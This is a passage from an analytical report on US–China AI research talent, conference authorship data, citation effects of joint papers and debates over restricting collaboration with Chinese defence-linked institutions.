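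Eighty of the authors had previously had a US affiliation, and most of them are now in China. Among all the authors who had moved internationally, 70.3% ended up there. The sample cannot support Johnston and Zegart's conclusion that America has a retention problem, because it includes only people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers. A Chinese graduate of Berkeley who stayed in California to work for Google could not appear in it, so it would show a high rate of return even if almost everyone stayed in America. The Carnegie study avoids this problem by starting with people who were at US institutions and tracking where they went.

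The Hoover data are better evidence that China can staff a leading laboratory largely with people it trained. The Economist reported that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China, but Johnston and Zegart found that only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Both findings may be right, since the two groups differ and a foreign affiliation can come from a visiting post or a job as well as a degree.

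### How well NeurIPS represents the field

All the NeurIPS studies depend on who chooses to publish there. The Economist says its results may exaggerate China's strength because Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and because Chinese companies tend to release their models openly, which encourages their staff to publish. Many of America's best researchers work at companies that keep their methods secret. If this secrecy has grown since 2019, some of the fall in the US share reflects Americans publishing less, not a change in where researchers work.

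Company staff lists offer a partial check on the conference data, but they vary widely. A leaked list of researchers in Meta's new "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The OpenAI list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, which probably lowers the figure. At NeurIPS, the comparable share for US institutions was 35%, so the conference data may be a poor guide to any particular company.

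Author data can also mislead about where people work. Praas and colleagues counted the active affiliations that authors had registered with OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, and found a growing number of authors with two affiliations. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University ranked first and Google second by this method. For ICLR 2026, AI World switched to the affiliations printed on the papers, which it considers more reliable, so its figures for the two conferences are not strictly comparable.

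A dispute in March 2026 may make the next round of data harder to interpret. NeurIPS had previously barred submissions only from organisations on the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals List, which often targets militants and drug traffickers. On 23 March it published a handbook that extended the ban to any organisation under US sanctions, which would have shut out companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, according to The Wire China. Two days later the China Computer Federation urged researchers not to submit papers or do academic work for the conference, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation for technology professionals, said it would stop funding members to attend.

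NeurIPS reversed the rule later that day and apologised, Baptista reported for Reuters. It blamed a misunderstanding with its legal team and restored the narrower ban. CAST did not fully relent and still refuses to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assesses scientists' work. One Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit, for fear of harming their careers.

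This year's NeurIPS conference takes place in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, with workshops from 11 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). No breakdown of its authors by country appears to have been published yet. A fall in China's share of authors could simply mean that Chinese researchers sent their papers elsewhere because of the boycott. A steady or rising share would be stronger evidence of China's growing importance in the field.

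### Recent figures that are probably not MacroPolo's

Some figures now circulating under MacroPolo's name suggest the opposite. An unsigned page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on the website that once held MacroPolo's archive, presents a "Version 3.0" based on conferences in 2024 and 2025. It puts the Chinese-origin share of authors at 38%, and lists 72% of those authors as working in the United States and only 11% in China.

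These numbers are very unlikely to come from MacroPolo. When MacroPolo closed, it announced that no new work would appear on the site. Later in 2026, the site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, described an "independent research platform" without naming an owner. The site also had an article credited to MacroPolo, *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing — And Then Leaving* (2024), but its text and figures differ from those in MacroPolo's original, *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*.

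The data are also implausible. "Version 3.0" gives the share of Chinese-origin researchers who were in China in 2019 as 16%, but MacroPolo's own figure was 34%. It supposedly covers every author at NeurIPS 2024, yet lists only 4,622 people on 3,587 papers. The Economist found almost 4,000 people on 600 papers a year later.

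## Who gains from joint papers and researcher moves

In a 2022 comparison, CSET found that US–China joint papers made up 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers (those in the top 5% by citations) in 2019. The share is the same for both countries because they produced equal numbers of highly cited papers that year. In 2010, Chinese researchers had produced half as many as Americans.

CSET's 24% can't be compared directly with WIRED's figure for NeurIPS in 2025, where joint papers were 2.7% of the total. CSET divided the number of joint papers by one country's papers, while WIRED divided it by every paper at the conference, including those with no author in either country. CSET also found that the two countries together published about 65% of the world's highly cited AI papers. If each had 100 such papers, 24 of them joint, they would have 176 between them, the world total would be about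 270, and joint papers would be about 9% of it. The remaining gap between 9% and 2.7% is weak evidence of a decline in collaboration, since the 9% covers the most cited work in the whole field and the 2.7% covers everything one conference accepted.

Showing that joint papers do better than others would also require comparing the 24% with their share of all papers in the same year. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* puts papers with Chinese co-authors at 14% of American AI papers, but that is an average for 1991–2019, and the 2019 share was probably higher.

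### Citations to joint papers

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, compared joint papers with similar papers that had no partner in the other country. They used 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021, taken from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large publication database. Their matched comparison worked as follows:

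1. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who by convention usually heads the laboratory behind the work.
2. They divided each country's papers into those with at least one co-author in the other country and those without. A paper with American and Chinese authors but a last author in Germany counted for neither country.
3. They matched joint papers with others that had the same publication year, team size and last-author institution. Joint papers tend to have larger teams, and Chinese-led ones come more often from top institutions, so a simple comparison would have favoured them.
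4. They compared the citations that the two groups received in their first two years.

Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than the papers they were matched with throughout the period. For American-led papers, having Chinese co-authors made no difference in the first decade, but in the last five years the joint papers received more citations. This difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but with thousands of papers a year even a small advantage can be significant. The timing is consistent with Chinese partners having more to offer American laboratories as China's research improved.

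The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science, including databases and computer security. It also remained when AlShebli and colleagues counted citations over five years and when they used a broader definition of AI.

### Does collaboration improve the research?

Joint papers could receive more citations even if collaboration added nothing. Strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, and they may work across twelve time zones only on their most promising projects.

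To test this, AlShebli and colleagues compared joint papers with other papers by the same last author. Few authors had enough papers of both kinds, so the team loosened the matching and allowed publication dates to differ by up to two years. The advantage remained, especially in recent years, so better laboratory heads cannot fully explain it. But a professor may still choose her best student's best idea for the joint project, which this check would not detect.

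A joint paper may also reach a wider audience, because its authors have colleagues in two countries who might cite it. AlShebli and colleagues tried to remove this effect by ignoring American citations to American-led papers and Chinese citations to Chinese-led ones. But their method still counts the citations that matter most here, such as those an American-led paper receives from its Tsinghua co-author's colleagues in China. Counting only citations from third countries would have been a better test.

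Joint papers appeared more often at five leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR. This is harder to explain by audience, because reviewers there do not see the authors' names. It suggests that joint papers are better on average. It doesn't show that collaboration made them better, because this comparison did not match papers by team size or institution, and stronger teams probably send more of their work to these conferences.

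The data also end in 2021, before large language models became the focus of much of the field. Chinese laboratories have since become leading developers of openly released models, while many American companies have become more secretive. Either change could have affected how valuable it is to work with a partner in the other country.

AlShebli and colleagues also suggest, tentatively, that the United States could lose more than China from a break. Among the partner countries they examined, American-led papers had the most impact when the partner was China. Chinese-led papers had more impact with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada than with Americans. A break would therefore end the United States' highest-impact partnership but not China's. But this ranking is based on citations per paper and doesn't account for how many papers each partnership produces.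 The United States is China's largest research partner, so China could still lose more in total.

### Scientists who move

The same study followed scientists who first published from one country and later from the other. It compared them with scientists in their new country who had not moved, matched on career length, output and citations.

| Scientists now in | Partners in | Rate of collaboration, movers | Rate of collaboration, others |
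|---|---|---|---|
| China | United States | 54% | 3% |
| United States | China | 42% | 1.5% |

AlShebli and colleagues describe these rates in their text as the likelihood that a scientist collaborates, but define them in the chart caption as the share of the scientists' papers with such partners. The gap is very large under either definition.

Some continued collaboration after a move is unsurprising, since movers already had colleagues in the country they left and often published papers afterwards that they had started before moving. But the ties lasted far longer than unfinished papers could explain. Among scientists who moved to China, the rate of collaboration with the country they left fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% a decade later. Among those who moved to the United States, it rose from 45% to 51%. American researchers therefore often keep a collaborator when a scientist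 leaves for China, and rules that discourage contact afterwards would increase the loss from the departure.

China seems to have benefited from these moves, since the scientists it attracted from the United States were more experienced, more productive and more cited than those who went the other way. However, the study leaves out anyone who moved before publishing, including many of the Chinese students who came to America for graduate school and who are a large part of what the United States gains. A Carnegie Endowment study found that most established Chinese-origin researchers stayed in the United States. Carnegie also notes that authors from China contribute at least as much to America's top AI papers as authors from the United States do.

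### Papers with defence-linked partners

Citation counts do not measure a paper's military usefulness, which is what worries supporters of restrictions. A rarely cited paper can help an engineer improve a radar. Citation counts also do not show which country gains more. The United States may be worse off if a project produces better science for both countries but mainly helps Chinese weapons designers.

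*CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the majority staff of two US House committees, argues that joint research is risky even when the results are published, because researchers who work together also exchange know-how that never appears in the paper, such as how to make a method work. The report objects that US export rules restrict the sale of sensitive technology to blacklisted Chinese universities but allow Americans to do research with those universities if they intend to publish it.

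Several investigations have counted the papers that cause concern. *Fox in the Henhouse*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, covers research with Pentagon funding, and the same committee's *Containment Breach* (2025) covers research with Energy Department funding. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) looked for papers written with any of 45 Chinese defence laboratories, whatever their funding. These counts are not fully independent, because Stoff and Eads also supplied data for *Fox in the Henhouse*.

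| Source | Joint papers covered | Period | Total | With defence-linked partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CCP on the Quad* | Pentagon-funded | 2014–2024 | 8,829 | More than 2,000 |
| House Select Committee on the CCP | Pentagon-funded | June 2023–June 2025 | About 1,400 | Over 700 |
| House Select Committee on China | Energy Department-funded | June 2023–June 2025 | About 4,350 | About 2,200 |
| Stoff and colleagues | With 45 defence laboratories | January 2019–July 2025 | 1,793 | 1,793 |

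AI makes up a small part of the first count. *CCP on the Quad* lists 695 papers on AI and autonomy, about 8% of the total. These had a Chinese co-author, though not necessarily a defence-linked one. If defence-linked partners were as common on AI papers as on the others, they would appear on roughly 160 AI papers over ten years.

Even the 695 depends on how the staff sorted the papers. The report's 16 categories of strategic technology add up to exactly 8,829, so every paper went into one of them, with no category for ordinary science. A paper that used AI to study proteins may be among the 1,759 on biology and biotechnology. This sorting also weakens the report's claim that the "vast majority" of the papers concern sensitive technologies.

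How the House reports define "defence-linked" matters more. They include about 60 universities that a Chinese defence agency helps to supervise, among them Tsinghua and Peking University. An ordinary image-recognition paper from Stanford and Tsinghua could therefore count as work with China's defence sector, and Tsinghua is one of the largest contributors to NeurIPS. This definition may suit an investigation of where research could end up, but it cannot identify which papers had a military purpose.

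Stoff and colleagues used a narrower definition and tried to include only laboratories that the Chinese government designates for defence, but they still had to use judgement. The laboratory with the most papers, a powder metallurgy centre at Central South University with 285, has no defence designation on its website. They classified it as a defence laboratory partly because an archived page from 2019 said it had supplied materials for "strategic weapons", which is good evidence. The four most active laboratories account for 37% of the papers. Three specialise in materials and the fourth in computational physics, so AI is probably a small part of this count too.

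Stoff and colleagues also report that American authors on these papers credited federal grants worth at least $943.5 million. That is the full value of the grants, some of which support large research centres, so much less money went into the joint work. Stoff's team acknowledges that publication data are "a crude measure" and give little insight into what the partners did together.

The strongest evidence of military benefit comes from materials science. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body. According to these documents, a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. If the documents are genuine, they show a benefit that citation counts would not reveal.

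The committee's evidence on AI is less direct. One example is a 2025 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two American universities, and Beihang University, which has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. The paper is about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model for making a series of choices under uncertainty. A US Navy grant for planning the missions of autonomous swarms helped pay for it. The grant shows that the Navy saw a possible military use, but the same mathematics can guide a warehouse robot, and the paper alone is not evidence that China's military used the work.

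### Openness, restriction and selective restriction

AlShebli and colleagues conclude from their citation and migration data that science could benefit if the two countries promoted collaboration and the movement of researchers. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that it would be "a massive loss" if researchers stopped exchanging ideas across borders. He pointed out that Western researchers invented the neural network architecture behind today's models, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have since changed other industry practices.

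Anyone can read published results without being a co-author. In Rao's examples, American engineers could learn from DeepSeek's papers and Qwen's open models without writing anything with their developers. Ending joint papers would therefore do less harm than ending all exchange.

Co-authors learn things that readers cannot, such as which approaches failed and what a laboratory plans to try next. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues that without joint work, American scientists would no longer learn early about Chinese advances, while China would keep learning from open American papers. The House reports also say that collaboration transfers unpublished knowledge, but their concern is what China learns. The disagreement is largely about which country learns more, which neither citations nor paper counts can show.

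John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, wants much tighter restrictions. His SAFE Research Act would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. It would also deny Pentagon funding to universities that partner with those institutions. Stoff and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass the bill in February 2026. Moolenaar and Stoff's group both rely on the counts of papers with defence-linked partners.

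The effect of such a law would depend on which institutions it covered. The 45 laboratories in Stoff and colleagues' count produce about 270 joint papers a year. Stoff earlier counted about 27,000 papers over six years, or 4,500 a year, from a wider group of institutions that were affiliated with the military or supported defence research. The Quincy Institute cites about 45,000 US–China joint papers across all sciences in 2022. A ban on work with the 45 laboratories would therefore affect fewer than 1% of joint papers, while a ban covering the wider group would affect about 10%. These figures are rough because they come from different databases. In AI, the wider ban could affect a much larger share if it included Tsinghua and Peking University.

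The Quincy Institute objects that China's science has kept improving while collaboration has fallen, so cutting ties does not seem to slow it. This is weak evidence, since China might have improved faster with more American partners. Supporters of the bill can also argue that American taxpayers should not fund research that helps China's military, even if China could manage without it.

The Quincy Institute proposes a selective approach called "smart openness". It would build on the two countries' science and technology agreement, which they renewed in December 2024 with new provisions on reciprocity, data security and disputes. Stephan Robin, who wrote ASPI's study, also wants something between openness and separation. Kan and Meghjani quote his call for "recoupling on new terms, built around trusted networks" in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*.

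The Quincy Institute compares fields to show that separation is already selective. Over a decade, joint papers on advanced neural network applications fell by 54%, while those on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by 78%. But security concerns can't explain all of the differences, because joint papers on a method of water treatment, which few people would call a sensitive technology, fell by 46%.

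Restricting collaboration by field would be especially hard in AI, because the same methods have many uses. CSET found that China's highly cited papers were concentrated in areas including general-purpose computer vision and AI for surveillance. A funding agency could refuse to support joint work on tracking people in crowds, but the underlying vision methods also help doctors read scans.

Restricting by partner is easier to define, although American researchers may not recognise a defence laboratory. Only two of the 45 that Stoff and colleagues studied use the word "defence" in an English version of their name. Official lists can help, and the US government has begun to rely on them more. In a law that took effect in January 2025, Congress barred Pentagon-funded research with institutions on one list. That December the Pentagon decided to stop funding basic research by companies on another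 list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. The second measure only restricts funding, which is much narrower than a ban on writing papers with those companies.
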